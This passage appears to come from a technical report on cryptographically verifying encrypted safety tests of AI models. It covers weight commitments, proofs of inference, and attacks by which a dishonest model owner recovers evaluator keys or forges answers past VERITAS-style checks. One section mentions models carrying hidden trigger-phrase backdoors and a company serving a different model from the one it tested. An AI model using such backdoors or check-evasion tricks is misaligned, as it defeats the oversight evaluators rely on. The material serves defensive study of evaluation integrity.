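| Photograph classifier | 3.9 million | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours | 8 days |
| BERT language model | 85 million | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

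The added time overstates what a test of an existing model would need, because it includes checking the committed training data as well as committing to the finished model. But the relative overhead is larger for answering a single question, which is much quicker than training. Even with polynomial commitments, the checks took at least ten times as long as the answer itself, adding between a few seconds and a few minutes. With SHA3, a single answer from the photograph classifier took more than 30 hours over a simulated long-distance network.

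Storage differs just as widely. The receipt Arc gives the client for each prediction takes up 720 bytes with polynomial commitments and 608 bytes with SHA3. The receipt for BERT takes up 11 gigabytes with Pedersen commitments to every value.

These times are for secure computation, so they don't carry over directly to FHE. The ranking probably does, since bit operations are also inefficient in most proofs. The evaluator can reduce the work further by asking for one proof that covers many questions, because the owner then has to open the commitment only once.

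### From the deployed file to the encrypted model

The owner may already have published a SHA-256 hash of the file that its servers load. This hash can't be used directly as C, because the numbers in the file differ from those in the FHE computation.

Deployed weights are usually floating-point numbers, which store a few significant digits and an exponent. FHE schemes need whole numbers, so the owner multiplies each weight by a scaling factor and rounds the result. The owner then arranges these whole numbers in slots, sometimes repeating or reordering values and filling unused slots with zeros. Any of these steps changes the hash completely, even if the model's answers stay almost the same.

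Rounding can also give different weight files the same encoding. One version of the one-layer model might have weights 1.98 and −1.02 and bias 1.01, and another 2.03, −0.96 and 0.97. On the question (5, 3), they answer 7.85 and 8.24. With a scaling factor of 1, both round to weights 2 and −1 and bias 1, which give 8. A commitment to the encoded weights therefore can't show which of the two files they came from.

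A scaling factor of 100 would distinguish the two files, but the first file's encoded weights would become 198 and −102. The noise in the toy example would rise from 8 to 798, beyond the limit of 50. An owner who wants to represent the weights more precisely has to use larger FHE parameters, which slow down the test.

To link the file to the test, both sides need a public conversion rule. It has to specify the scaling factors, how to round ties, the order of the values and what goes into unused slots. If the weights are public, anyone can apply the rule to the file and check C, as long as the owner also reveals r. If they are secret, the owner can make a second commitment D = Com(v; s), where v is the contents of the file and s is another random value, and prove once that

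D opens to v, C opens to w, and w = Encode(v).

For a weight v and a scaling factor S, correct rounding means that S·v and the rounded value w differ by at most one half. The proof therefore needs one range check per weight, plus a rule for ties. Proving that the weights were rearranged correctly takes less computation, because many proof systems have a built-in way to show that two positions contain the same value. The owner has to produce the proof only once for each version of the model. If D is an ordinary file hash, the proof must also cover the computation of that hash, including all its bit operations. An auditor whom both sides trust could instead read the file, apply the conversion rule and sign the pair of commitments.

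The commitment and the FHE scheme may also use different moduli. FHE works modulo q and the commitment works modulo its own prime p, so each weight needs two forms. The range condition helps because a small whole number has an unambiguous equivalent in both. In Arc, which has a similar mismatch, conversion made up 35% to 66% of the overhead that the commitment added to each answer. For the photograph classifier, conversion took 25 seconds under settings that protect against a malicious participant. A server can save the converted weights and reuse them.

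If the owner retrained the model to make it suitable for FHE, the encoded weights belong to a different model, and no conversion rule can link them to the original weights. The owner can only compare how the two models behave.

### What a commitment cannot show

A commitment proves that one set of weights produced all the answers, but the owner chose those weights. If they had committed to (0, 0) and 4 before the test, every proof would succeed and every answer would be 4. The score on a varied test would reveal a model this crude, but a subtler choice would be harder to notice.

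The owner might have a stronger model but commit to a weaker one, particularly if a high score on dangerous capabilities would bring restrictions. The proofs would still be valid. To find out what other models exist, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the test, such as records of the owner's training runs.

The committed model may also have hidden behaviour. If the owner trained it to respond differently to a secret phrase, the commitment fixes that behaviour too, and a test that never uses the phrase won't reveal it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, warn that a developer could similarly train a model to do well on a particular set of benchmarks and then serve exactly that model. It would pass every cryptographic check despite being a bad model.

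Even so, a commitment gives later investigators a fixed reference. The Artemis paper suggests that the owner can publish further proofs about the same C, for example about the model's accuracy or fairness. Arc also links the model to commitments to its training data. If a prediction later looks suspicious, the client can request an audit of which training examples influenced it most. If the owner supplies a different model for the audit, the check against the receipt fails and identifies the owner as responsible.

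The commitment also does not show that customers use the tested model. A company could tune one version of a model for safety at the expense of performance, report that version's safety results and then serve the untuned version. South and colleagues compare this risk to the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

### Challenging the deployed model

The design by South and colleagues starts with an evaluation on public questions. EZKL converts the model into a form that works with proofs and produces a large proving key for the provider and a small verification key for everyone else. The provider runs the model on each question and publishes the answer, a proof and H(W), a hash of the weights. A reader can check that the same weights produced all the answers. If the provider doesn't want to publish individual answers, which others could use to train a copy of the model, it can use a further proof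 to reveal only the overall score.

Once the model is in use, a customer who receives an answer y* to a question x* can challenge it. The provider must then prove that a model with the same H(W) gives y* for x*. The provider can't tell in advance which answers will be challenged, so it can't use the real model only for those. It can save the inputs and outputs and compute the proof later, so ordinary answers aren't delayed.

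Random challenges detect frequent substitution quickly. If the provider uses another model for a quarter of its answers, ten random challenges have a 94% chance of including at least one of those answers. If it does so for one answer in a hundred, the chance drops to about 10%. The true detection rates would be lower, because the provider passes whenever the committed model would have given the same answer.

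The proof also uses rounded weights, so South and colleagues accept answers that match within accuracy bounds. If the bounds are loose, a model that differs only slightly from the committed one could pass. When a language model samples its words at random, the provider must also be able to reproduce the random choices.

To fund the proofs, South and colleagues suggest that customers pay for challenges and receive a reward when the provider fails one. If a proof costs c and the probability of making a challenge is p, they propose a reward of c/p. This covers the customer's expected costs only if each challenge has at least probability p of exposing the provider, so a customer who rarely receives a dishonest answer could lose money.

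South and colleagues tested eight kinds of model. Four small ones, including a linear regression and a random forest, took less than three seconds to prove. The others took longer:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one run | Size of proving key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 390 MB |
| LSTM, an older type of sequence model | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 4.1 GB |
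| Generator of face images | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 219 GB |

Checking any of these proofs took less than three seconds. Proving time depends more on the number of operations in a run than on the number of parameters, which is why nanoGPT took far longer than the larger image generator. A language model also needs a separate proof for each token it generates. At 2,781 seconds per token, a 100-token answer would take about 77 hours to prove on one machine, although several machines could share the work.

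An evaluator could use the same sampling in an encrypted test, for example by requiring proofs for 10 of 200 answers. It should choose the 10 at random before decrypting anything, since picking answers that look strange would tell the owner something about their contents. The evaluator would have to decrypt the other 190 answers without any proof that they are safe to decrypt.

To extend the guarantee from the encrypted test to the deployed model, the owner needs to use the same commitment D to the deployed file in both. The conversion proof links the test to D, and each successful challenge links an answer given to a customer to D. The owner should publish D so that the evaluator and the customers can confirm they have the same one.

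The proving speeds that South and colleagues measured are now far out of date. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that FlashProve can prove 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU for the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. That is about 300,000 times as fast as the nanoGPT proofs, for a model 1.6 million times as large. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

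For models with public weights, the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and LambdaClass developed CommitLLM, which also relies on commitments and audits but lets the provider keep using ordinary GPU software. Both systems make checking the deployed model more realistic. But they work on prompts that the provider can read, so their speeds don't apply to proofs about an encrypted test.

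## Keeping the test secret when the server misbehaves

A model owner who departs from the agreed computation can learn the questions as well as change the score. Standard FHE keeps the questions secret only if the owner learns nothing about what the returned ciphertexts decrypt to. The evaluator usually reveals something about this by publishing a score, complaining that an answer is garbled or asking for a second run. Any behaviour that reveals such information to the owner is a decryption oracle.

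Knabenhans, Viand and colleagues argue in *vFHE* (2024) that careful design can reduce these signals but can't remove them all, because a client that never reacted couldn't act on its results. An evaluator also has to react, since a safety test is meant to inform somebody's decision.

### Ciphertexts that return the question or the key

In the simplest attack, the owner sends the encrypted question back as the answer. In the one-layer example, the ciphertext for the first number was (1234, 9141), which the evaluator would decrypt to 5. An evaluator who publishes each answer would publish the question. If the evaluator publishes only a score, the owner can still use it to learn about the questions. For example, the owner can compute under encryption whether each question concerns a certain virus, and return a sensible answer only if it does.

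Recovering the secret key is worse, because the owner can then read every ciphertext made with that key, including any saved from earlier runs. Viand and colleagues illustrate this with an attack by Chenal and Tang on BV, an early and fairly simple FHE scheme. To decrypt a BV ciphertext (c₀, c₁), the evaluator computes

c₀ + c₁·S (mod q)

and takes the remainder modulo t. With an honest ciphertext, the sum cancels the mask and the remainder removes the noise, which in BV is always a multiple of t. But if the owner returns (0, 1), the sum is 0 + 1·S, which is the key itself. With suitable parameters, the key's coefficients are small enough for the remainder to leave them unchanged.

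The toy scheme scales its messages by 100 and subtracts the mask, so the equivalent ciphertext is (9900, 0), where 9900 stands for −100. To decrypt it, the evaluator computes 0 − 9900·7, which is 700 modulo 10,000, and divides by 100 to get 7, the secret key. The zero looks suspicious, but the owner can hide it by adding (2500, 7506), the encryption of zero from the evaluator's public key. The result, (2400, 7506), also decrypts to 7.

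The owner doesn't need to build such a ciphertext, because the evaluation key for relinearisation is already an encryption of S². The owner can return that key as an answer, and it looks like any other ciphertext.

### Learning from garbled answers

These attacks require the evaluator to reveal a whole decrypted value, which is uncommon. Decryption-failure attacks only require the evaluator to reveal whether an answer decrypted correctly. The owner prepares a ciphertext whose noise exceeds the limit for some keys but not others, then watches how the evaluator reacts.

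Suppose the owner of the one-layer model knows that s is a small positive whole number. They return (9993, 800), where 9993 stands for −7. The evaluator computes 800 + 7·7 = 849 and reads 8. Next the owner returns (9992, 800), and the evaluator computes 800 + 8·7 = 856 and reads 9. If the owner can tell that the reading changed, they know that 7s is below 50 and 8s is at least 50, so s must be 7.

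A real key has thousands of coefficients. If it has 8,192 and each is −1, 0 or 1, the key contains about 13,000 bits, so an owner who learned one bit from each reaction would need about 13,000 reactions to recover it. Knabenhans and colleagues warn that the number needed can be extremely small. Packing lets the owner test many coefficients with one ciphertext, and the main limit is how much each reaction reveals. The owner can also stop before testing every coefficient, because each one they learn makes the rest of the key easier to compute.

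### Honest results can leak the key too

With CKKS, the owner may be able to recover the key without cheating if somebody publishes decrypted results in full, as Li and Micciancio (2021) showed in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*.

In the honest run of the one-layer model, the evaluator obtained 808 and rounded it to 8. CKKS doesn't remove the noise, so the evaluator would report 8.08. The owner has the ciphertext (8147, 7837) and can now solve

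7837 − 8147·s = 808 (mod 10,000),

which has the single solution s = 7. Li and Micciancio did this with real parameters and recovered the key within seconds. Their attack worked on all the main open-source libraries that implemented CKKS, using ordinary results such as means and variances. The libraries had implemented the scheme faithfully, but the definition of security behind it did not consider published decryptions.

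OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* describes the problem as affecting certain special applications. A model test with published answers is one of them. The usual remedy is for the evaluator to add random noise to each decrypted result before releasing it, which makes the result less accurate. *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* (Li, Micciancio and colleagues, 2022) bases this remedy on differential privacy, a theory of how much a published figure reveals about the data behind it.

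### Why a valid proof may not protect the key

A proof that the owner evaluated the function correctly does not rule out these attacks if the owner can choose extreme inputs. Viand and colleagues point out that an owner can control the result completely by setting a linear layer's weights to zero, as in the earlier constant-answer example. If the protocol lets the owner supply the bias as a ciphertext, the owner can choose the one that decrypts to the key and truthfully prove that they evaluated the layer.

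Requiring plain numbers for the weights and bias prevents that, but oversized weights can still reveal the noise. Suppose an encryption of 5 has noise 3. If the owner multiplies it by 16, the noise becomes 48 and the evaluator correctly reads 80. If the owner multiplies it by 17, the noise becomes 51 and the evaluator reads 86 instead of 85. An owner who learns that only the second answer was wrong knows the original noise was 3 or −3. Both proofs would be valid. Since the noise protects the key, the owner must not be able to measure it.

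The range condition on the weights prevents this. The commitment also makes it harder, because the owner can't use a weight of 16 on one question and 17 on the next. But the commitment alone isn't enough, because a single committed weight of 17 would still garble some answers and not others, depending on their noise.

### The security notions and how they rank

Cryptographers define the secrecy of an encryption scheme through a game. An attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them (the challenge) and guesses which it was. The scheme is secure if no practical attacker does noticeably better than by tossing a coin. The definitions differ in what else the attacker may see:

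- In IND-CPA, the attacker can obtain encryptions of any messages but never sees a decryption.
- In IND-CPA-D, which Li and Micciancio introduced, the attacker also sees decryptions of results that somebody computed honestly from messages the attacker knows.
- In IND-CCA1, the attacker can have any ciphertext decrypted, even a malformed one, but only until the challenge arrives.
- In IND-SA, which Walter (2024), in *What Have SNARGs Ever Done for FHE?*, introduced, the attacker can submit any ciphertext at any time but must state which function and which stored inputs produced it. The decryption procedure can check this claim. The attacker gets no decryption if the correct result would differ between the two candidate messages.

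IND-CPA is the weakest of these security definitions, and all the standard FHE schemes meet it. If decryption always gives the correct result, IND-CPA-D is equivalent to IND-CPA, because the attacker can already work out every permitted decryption. For approximate schemes, IND-CPA-D is strictly stronger, and plain CKKS does not meet it.

The exact schemes BFV, BGV and TFHE also fail IND-CPA-D when decryption errors happen often enough for an attacker to find or provoke them. Researchers thought these schemes were immune until Cheon, Choe and colleagues (2024) and Checri, Sirdey and colleagues (2024), in *On the practical CPAD security of "exact" and threshold FHE schemes*, showed otherwise. The designer can prevent these attacks by making errors negligibly rare, but this slows the computation. According to Zama's *Drifting Towards Better Error Probabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption*,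 tolerating a small error rate can save considerable computation and memory.

Making errors rare is not always enough to protect the key. In *IND-CPA-D of Relaxed Functional Bootstrapping*, Liu, Wang and Fisch (2025) attacked a fast type of bootstrapping and recovered the key within 10 minutes, even when bootstrapping failures were negligibly rare. They also found a fix that adds almost no computation.

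IND-CCA1 is much harder to achieve. *Relations Among New CCA Security Notions for Approximate FHE* (Brzuska, Canard and colleagues, 2025) describes BFV, BGV, CKKS and TFHE as trivially insecure under it, since the attacker can submit ciphertexts like (0, 1) for decryption. A stronger notion, IND-CCA2, also lets the attacker request decryptions after receiving the challenge ciphertext, of anything except the challenge itself. No FHE scheme can achieve it, because the attacker can add 1 to the challenge, have the result decrypted and subtract 1.

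Walter shows that IND-SA is strictly stronger than IND-CPA, but that neither IND-SA nor IND-CCA1 implies the other. IND-SA fits a model test better than IND-CCA1 in one respect, because the evaluator reacts to answers after sending the questions, and IND-CCA1 considers only decryptions made before the secret message is sent.

### What a verified evaluation achieves

Viand and colleagues claimed that their combination of FHE and proofs reached IND-CCA1. Manulis and Nguyen refuted this in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Beyond IND-CCA1 Security* (2024). The owner can start with a malformed ciphertext instead of the evaluator's question, apply the agreed operations to it correctly, and prove that they did so.

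Walter's result explains what the proof still achieves. If the underlying scheme is IND-CPA secure and the proof is sound, the combination reaches IND-SA under these conditions:

- the evaluator encrypts all the inputs with its own secret key and stores the ciphertexts;
- the evaluator knows the function and checks each proof against that function and those ciphertexts;
- the FHE scheme is exact, with negligible decryption errors.

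The first two conditions suit a test in which only the evaluator supplies questions. But Walter assumes that the evaluator knows the whole function, whereas the weights in a model test are secret. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Efficient Public Verification* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a scheme that reaches IND-SA, also for a public function without private inputs from the server. The guarantee probably extends to secret weights if the owner proves that they know weights that match the commitment and lie within the agreed range, since this fixes a single function whose output is safe to decrypt. But Walter's proof does not cover that case, so a protocol that relies on this extension needs its own security proof.

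The third condition excludes CKKS, the usual scheme for encrypted neural networks. For approximate schemes, Brzuska and colleagues define a stronger notion, vCCA-D, and show how to achieve it. The designer starts with a version of CKKS that is already IND-CPA-D secure. The evaluator signs or otherwise authenticates its encrypted questions, and the owner proves that each answer was computed from those questions. vCCA-D is the strongest notion of its kind that anyone has shown to be achievable for both exact and approximate schemes. Brzuska and colleagues doubt that the general constructions will be efficient, but think they could work for limited classes of computation.

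Newer schemes reach IND-CCA1 in other ways. *GG-GSW* (Nguyen, 2026) does so without SNARKs and with only small changes to an existing scheme. It relies on a new mathematical assumption, which replaced an incorrect proof in an earlier version. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Chosen-Ciphertext Security from LWE* (Yang, Yu and Susilo, 2026) goes beyond IND-CCA1 using only the assumptions that ordinary FHE needs. IND-CCA1 concerns secrecy, so an evaluator using such a scheme would still need a proof that links the answers to the committed weights.

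None of these notions prevents a correct answer from revealing information about the question. If the evaluator publishes that the one-layer model answered 8, the owner knows that 2x₁ − x₂ = 7, which rules out most possible questions.

### A procedure for the evaluator

The evaluator should verify each proof before decrypting the answer, which requires storing the encrypted questions. At 200 to 1,200 kilobytes per ciphertext, a test of 200 questions with one ciphertext each takes up 40 to 240 megabytes. Verification can also require a long preparatory step, roughly as much work as running the function, but Walter notes that the evaluator can reuse the result as long as the function stays the same, as it does throughout a model test. The owner does most of the work, because it has to produce the proofs. Verifying before decrypting isn't possible with proofs under encryption, because the evaluator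 has to decrypt the proofs to check them. Cascudo and colleagues warn that such proofs are vulnerable to an owner who learns which ones the evaluator accepted.

The proof should also cover the range condition. A wide range requires larger FHE parameters, while a narrow one may exclude the model's real weights. The condition is only as reliable as the noise estimate behind it, and software can get that estimate wrong. According to a reply in *2024/116 and 2024/127 Attacks*, a discussion on OpenFHE's forum, one setting assumed that all additions involved independent ciphertexts. Repeatedly adding a ciphertext to itself makes the noise grow much faster. Ten doublings make the noise 1,024 times as large, but the library would have allowed for only ten ordinary additions.

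After grading the answers, the evaluator should publish only the total score. A whole-number score out of 200 can take 201 values, so it carries less than 8 bits of information, and the owner would need about 1,700 scores to learn a 13,000-bit key. That isn't a safe limit, since part of the key may be enough. The drawback of publishing only the total is that outsiders can't inspect individual answers or see where the model went wrong. Repeated runs also weaken the protection, because if the owner changes one answer and the total falls by one, they know the original answer was right.

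Using fresh keys for each session limits how many reactions the owner can collect about any one key. The evaluator then has to generate and send new evaluation keys, which are usually much larger than a ciphertext, and encrypt the questions again. No number of sessions per key is safe for every scheme, because Li and Micciancio show that for every number k, some approximate scheme is secure for k decryptions and completely insecure after one more. New keys also don't protect old ciphertexts. If the owner has kept the encrypted questions from the previous session and later recovers that session's key, it can read them, even if the evaluator has encrypted the same questions again under a new key.

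Finally, the evaluator should not allow a second attempt after a failed check or explain the failure. If anyone can check the proof, the owner learns nothing new from hearing that it failed, because they could have run the same check. But if the check uses the evaluator's secret key, each announcement may reveal something about that key. Commenting on an answer that passes the check but decrypts to nonsense carries the same risk, so the evaluator should only mark it wrong.

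Under this rule, a hardware fault could end an honest owner's test after days of computation. The test could also end because an unfamiliar question pushed a value outside the range of the model's polynomials, as happened in the experiments by Kern and colleagues. A dishonest owner could stop an unwelcome test by sending an invalid proof. The two sides should agree beforehand on how the evaluator will report an unfinished test. If they decide to start again, the evaluator should use new questions and new keys.

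### How returned ciphertexts can leak the weights

The evaluator can also misuse the exchange. It worked out both weights of the one-layer model from the returned mask and noise. The usual way to achieve circuit privacy is noise flooding, in which the owner adds an encryption of zero to the result. The fresh mask in that encryption hides the weighted sum of the old masks, and its large noise hides the small noise that depends on the weights.

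The flooding noise has to be far larger than the noise it hides. If every weight in the toy scheme lies between −8 and 8, the noise in the result is between −48 and 48, so the noises from two models differ by at most 96. If the owner adds a random whole number between −F and F, the evaluator's chance of telling the two models apart exceeds guessing by at most about 96/(2F). To keep that advantage below one in a million, F must be at least 48 million. The scaling factor Δ must then rise from 100 to more than 96 million, or the flooding would spoil the answer. The owner still has to prove that the added noise stays within the agreed bounds.

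In an exact scheme, rounding removes the flooding noise at decryption. In CKKS, the noise stays in the answer as an error, so the owner must scale up the messages to preserve accuracy, which again requires larger parameters. Proofs of this step for CKKS are recent, and the 2025 framework that Cascudo and colleagues build on gives performance estimates for only one small example, a single CKKS multiplication followed by noise flooding.

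*Fherret* (Huth, Joux and Santato, 2025) takes a different approach that is not specific to CKKS. The owner proves that it evaluated the function honestly, so the evaluator can decrypt safely, and the proof preserves circuit privacy. The proof requires the owner to evaluate additional random functions of the same kind under encryption. These evaluations can run in parallel, but the amount of data sent grows with the size of the function, which could be a serious obstacle for a model with billions of weights.

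Bootstrapping can also standardise a ciphertext before the owner returns it, but this takes a lot of computation. Viand and colleagues' definition of privacy for the server's inputs assumes that the client generates its keys and encrypts its inputs honestly. An evaluator who instead encrypts a question with unusually large noise might learn something about the weights, because the owner sized the flooding for normal noise. The owner could demand proof that each question is well formed, but Viand and colleagues expect this to be impractical in most settings. Circuit privacy also can't hide what the answers reveal. An evaluator can work out the one-layer model's two weights and bias from correct answers to three well-chosen questions alone, so the owner may also want to limit the number of questions.

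## Cheap checks with hidden known answers, and how they failed

Proving that every homomorphic operation was correct takes the owner an enormous amount of computation. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) note that some verifiable schemes are more than 10,000 times slower than the operations they verify. Hiding check questions with known answers among the real ones takes far less computation. The evaluator encrypts all the questions together and rejects the result if any check answer is wrong. The owner can't read the ciphertexts, so in theory they can't change the real answers without also changing some of the check answers.

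A model owner who can't read the checks can still compute with them, and in 2025 cryptographers used this to break the best-known version of the idea. Model tests add a second difficulty, because an evaluator who doesn't know the weights doesn't know the right answers.

### Authentication codes that survive computation

The idea came from the message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that a sender computes from a message and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can change the message and produce a matching tag. An ordinary MAC check would fail on the output of any computation, but a homomorphic MAC lets the owner combine the tags of the inputs into a valid tag for the result of the agreed function.

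Viand and colleagues distinguish these schemes by the order of tagging and encrypting. If the evaluator tags the message and sends the tag unencrypted beside the ciphertext, the tag itself has to hide the message. If the evaluator tags the ciphertext, the tag has to stay valid through relinearisation and other ciphertext maintenance, and the main scheme of this kind, by Fiore and colleagues, allows only one level of multiplication. Tagging the message and then encrypting both the message and the tag avoids these problems, because maintenance leaves the encrypted values unchanged. Gennaro and Wichs built one of the first schemes of this type, but checking a result took as much work as computing it. Catalano and Fiore made the check faster but limited the depth of the computation.

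### The two encodings of VERITAS

Chatel, Knabenhans and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Encodings for Secure Homomorphic Analytics*, developed both designs into VERITAS, an open-source library that supports every operation of the exact scheme BFV. VERITAS does not support CKKS, the scheme usually used for neural networks.

The first of its two encodings, replication, spreads each number over several slots of a packed ciphertext. Half of the slots, in secret positions, hold copies of the real number. The other half hold random check values. With four slots, the question (5, 3) for the one-layer model y = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 could look like this:

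| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | question | check | check | question |
| First input | 5 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Second input | 3 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Honest result | 8 | 17 | 2 | 8 |

In this setting the evaluator knows the model, so it works out beforehand that the checks should give 17 and 2. It accepts the answer 8 only if slots 2 and 3 hold those values and slots 1 and 4 agree. If the owner adds 1 to every slot, the check values change too and the evaluator rejects the answer. If the owner adds 1 to two slots at random, the change goes undetected only if those slots are the two copies, which is one of six possible pairs. With 64 slots, the number of possible choices rises to about 1.8 × 10^18.

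The second encoding turns each number m into a polynomial m + y·X. The evaluator picks a secret number α for the whole test and a random check value r for each input, then chooses y so that the polynomial equals r at X = α. All arithmetic is modulo a prime t. With t = 101, α = 10 and check values 25 and 13, the inputs 5 and 3 become 5 + 2X and 3 + X. The owner applies the model to the encrypted coefficients and gets

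2(5 + 2X) − (3 + X) + 1 = 8 + 3X.

The evaluator reads the answer, 8, from the constant term. It also checks that the polynomial's value at 10 is 38, the model's output on the check values (2·25 − 13 + 1). If the owner changes only the constant term, from 8 to 9, the value at 10 becomes 39 and the check fails. This encoding needs no copies, so each of the four slots can hold a different question.

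Chatel and colleagues measured how much time the encodings add for the server:

| Task | Plain FHE | Replication | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a passenger with a driver | 0.5 seconds | about 0.5 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| Estimating disease risk from DNA | 1.9 seconds | 22 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Averaging updates to a shared model | 0.2 seconds | 13 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Searching an encrypted list | 30 seconds | 1,500 seconds | 2,500 seconds |

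They also ran a two-layer network that recognises handwritten digits, the closest of their experiments to a model test. Plain FHE took the server 13 seconds per image. Replication added almost no time, because the images left enough slots free for the copies and checks. The polynomial encoding had an overhead of about three times the original running time.

Replication requires much more computation when the data already fills the slots, as does the polynomial encoding when the computation is deep. Each multiplication of two encoded values can double the degree of the polynomial, and each coefficient needs its own ciphertext. The encrypted search has seven multiplications in a row, which turns one ciphertext into 129. A network with 20 in a row would need over a million. To avoid this growth, VERITAS offers re-quadratisation, in which the client decrypts the highest coefficients partway through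 and sends back a shorter replacement. This cut the server's time for the search from 2,500 to 120 seconds.

The security claims hold only if the server never learns what an answer decrypted to or whether the check succeeded. Chatel and colleagues assume this, and they suggest that the client send dummy requests so that its behaviour reveals nothing. An evaluator who publishes a score can't fully meet that condition, and having to decrypt each answer before checking it exposes the evaluator to key-recovery attacks.

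### Blind hash

The blind hash of Lou, Santriaji and colleagues (2023) takes even less computation and works on matrix products. The evaluator puts its questions in the rows of a matrix A, draws a secret vector h, and adds the extra row hA before encrypting everything. The server multiplies the enlarged matrix by the weight matrix B. After decryption, the evaluator multiplies the answers by h and compares the result with the extra row. The server's time rose by about 2%, from 2,078 to 2,124 milliseconds. The vector h must stay secret, because a server that had it could add any matrix M to the answers and hM to the extra row and still pass the check.

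The authors suggest that the server's weights can stay private too, but the check never uses B, so it can't detect different weights. For example, if the questions are (5, 3) and (1, 0), h is (4, 9) and there is no bias, the extra row is (29, 12). The agreed weights (2, −1) give the answers 7 and 2, and the extra row gives 46, which equals 4·7 + 9·2. The weights (1, 1) give 8 and 1, and the extra row gives 41, which equals 4·8 + 9·1, so both models pass. Standard randomised checks of matrix products avoid this problem by using B, which the evaluator in a model test doesn't have. The blind hash also fails for an honest server once the model applies a nonlinear function, since the square of a sum differs from the sum of the squares.

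### Computing on the hidden positions

The security argument for replication relies on the server being unable to tell the copies from the checks. *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (Cheon and Jang, 2025) showed that the server can cheat without telling them apart. It can compute under encryption which slots hold the checks, then use the encrypted result to change only the other slots.

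In the four-slot example, the first input is (5, 9, 4, 5). The owner rotates a copy by one position, which gives (9, 4, 5, 5), and subtracts it from the original. The difference is (−4, 5, −1, 0), where the zero marks a slot that matches its neighbour. The owner then raises every slot to the power t − 1. Modulo a prime t, this turns any nonzero number into 1 and leaves zero as it is, so the result is (1, 1, 1, 0). Doing the same with rotations by two and three positions gives (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 1). Multiplying the three results together gives the selector

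c = (0, 1, 1, 0),

which is 1 on the checks and 0 on the copies of the question. The owner can't read c, but can return

c·f(x) + (1 − c)·g(x),

where f is the agreed model and g is any other. If g always answers one higher than f, the evaluator decrypts (9, 17, 2, 9). The checks are right and the copies agree, so it accepts 9.

Cheon and Jang can forge an answer with certainty against replication under FHE. Their selector raises a number to the power t − 1, which takes about 56 multiplications in a row if t has 56 bits. An encryption scheme that allowed only a few would therefore prevent this version of the attack. But an evaluator testing a large neural network has to allow many multiplications in a row anyway, and the owner can compute the selector alongside the model.

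The attack on the polynomial encoding is also certain to succeed under FHE, but it depends on re-quadratisation. Its algebra starts from the fact that α^(t−1) equals 1 for every nonzero α, so the polynomial 1 − X^(t−1) is zero at α even if the owner has no idea what α is. Adding it to 8 + 3X in the toy example gives

9 + 3X − X^100.

The constant term is now 9, while the value at α = 10 is still 38. An evaluator would notice 101 coefficients where it expected two, and with a realistic t the owner could not send them all. Re-quadratisation removes this obstacle because it repeatedly shortens polynomials while preserving what the check depends on. Cheon and Jang did not implement this attack, and a client could detect it by counting the requests for re-quadratisation. Without re-quadratisation, the owner receives nothing that depends on α alone, because every input has its own random check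 value. The polynomial encoding may therefore still be sound for shallow computations, which don't need re-quadratisation.

The same principle weakened vADDG, a scheme in which a server applies a secret random-looking function to an input it can't read. Its designers claimed 80 bits of security for their parameters, meaning a cheat would have one chance in 2^80, but the attack succeeds about once in 2^10 (roughly 1,000) attempts. *Verifiable encodings in multigroup fully homomorphic encryption* (2023) reused replication for data from several groups of users. Its argument that a server can't tamper undetected if it can't identify the checks fails for the same reason.

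### Separate keys as a partial repair

Cheon and Jang propose encrypting the positions under different keys to stop the owner from comparing them. The owner can't combine ciphertexts that have different keys, but can still guess, and succeeds with a probability of order 1/n, where n is the number of positions. In the simplest arrangement, the evaluator sends one real question and n − 1 checks, each under its own key, and the owner alters one ciphertext at random. With n = 64, the forgery succeeds once in 64 attempts. Reducing that to one in a million would take a million ciphertexts, each with its own set of evaluation keys.

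Cheon and Jang consider this level of protection useful against covert adversaries, who cheat only if they are unlikely to get caught. A well-known AI company might fit that description, since a failed check could damage its reputation. The evaluator is also more likely to catch cheating if the owner has to change several answers to affect the score. If each answer has its own 63 checks, the chance of changing five answers undetected is about one in a billion.

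Separate keys don't help if the checks look different from the questions, so the checks need to be plausible questions. VERITAS uses random numbers as checks, but real questions have structure, such as words in a sensible order or pixel values within a narrow range. The owner could test each ciphertext for that structure under encryption and alter only the ones that have it.

Another possible defence is encryption that allows only linear operations, since the selector for replication requires multiplying encrypted values. *Achieving vCCA security from the linear-only homomorphism assumption* (Checri, Clet and colleagues, 2025, last revised August 2026) bases strong secrecy guarantees on that restriction. Such encryption would suit a single linear layer but not a whole neural network. Chatel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the attacks or a repaired version of VERITAS.

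### The evaluator doesn't know the answers

Even an unbroken encoding would be hard to use in a model test, because the model's weights are secret. In the example, the evaluator had to apply the weights 2 and −1 itself to know that the checks should give 17 and 2. Viand and colleagues make the related point that, with MACs in general, only the client can create valid tags for new values, so these schemes do not support inputs that the server supplies.

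VERITAS gets around this in its medical example by treating the weights as a second encoded input. A medical institution adds check values to its weights when it encodes and encrypts them, and the patient can check the result without seeing the real weights. This works because the institution and the server are separate. In a model test, the owner plays both roles, so it would know the secret positions when it runs the computation.

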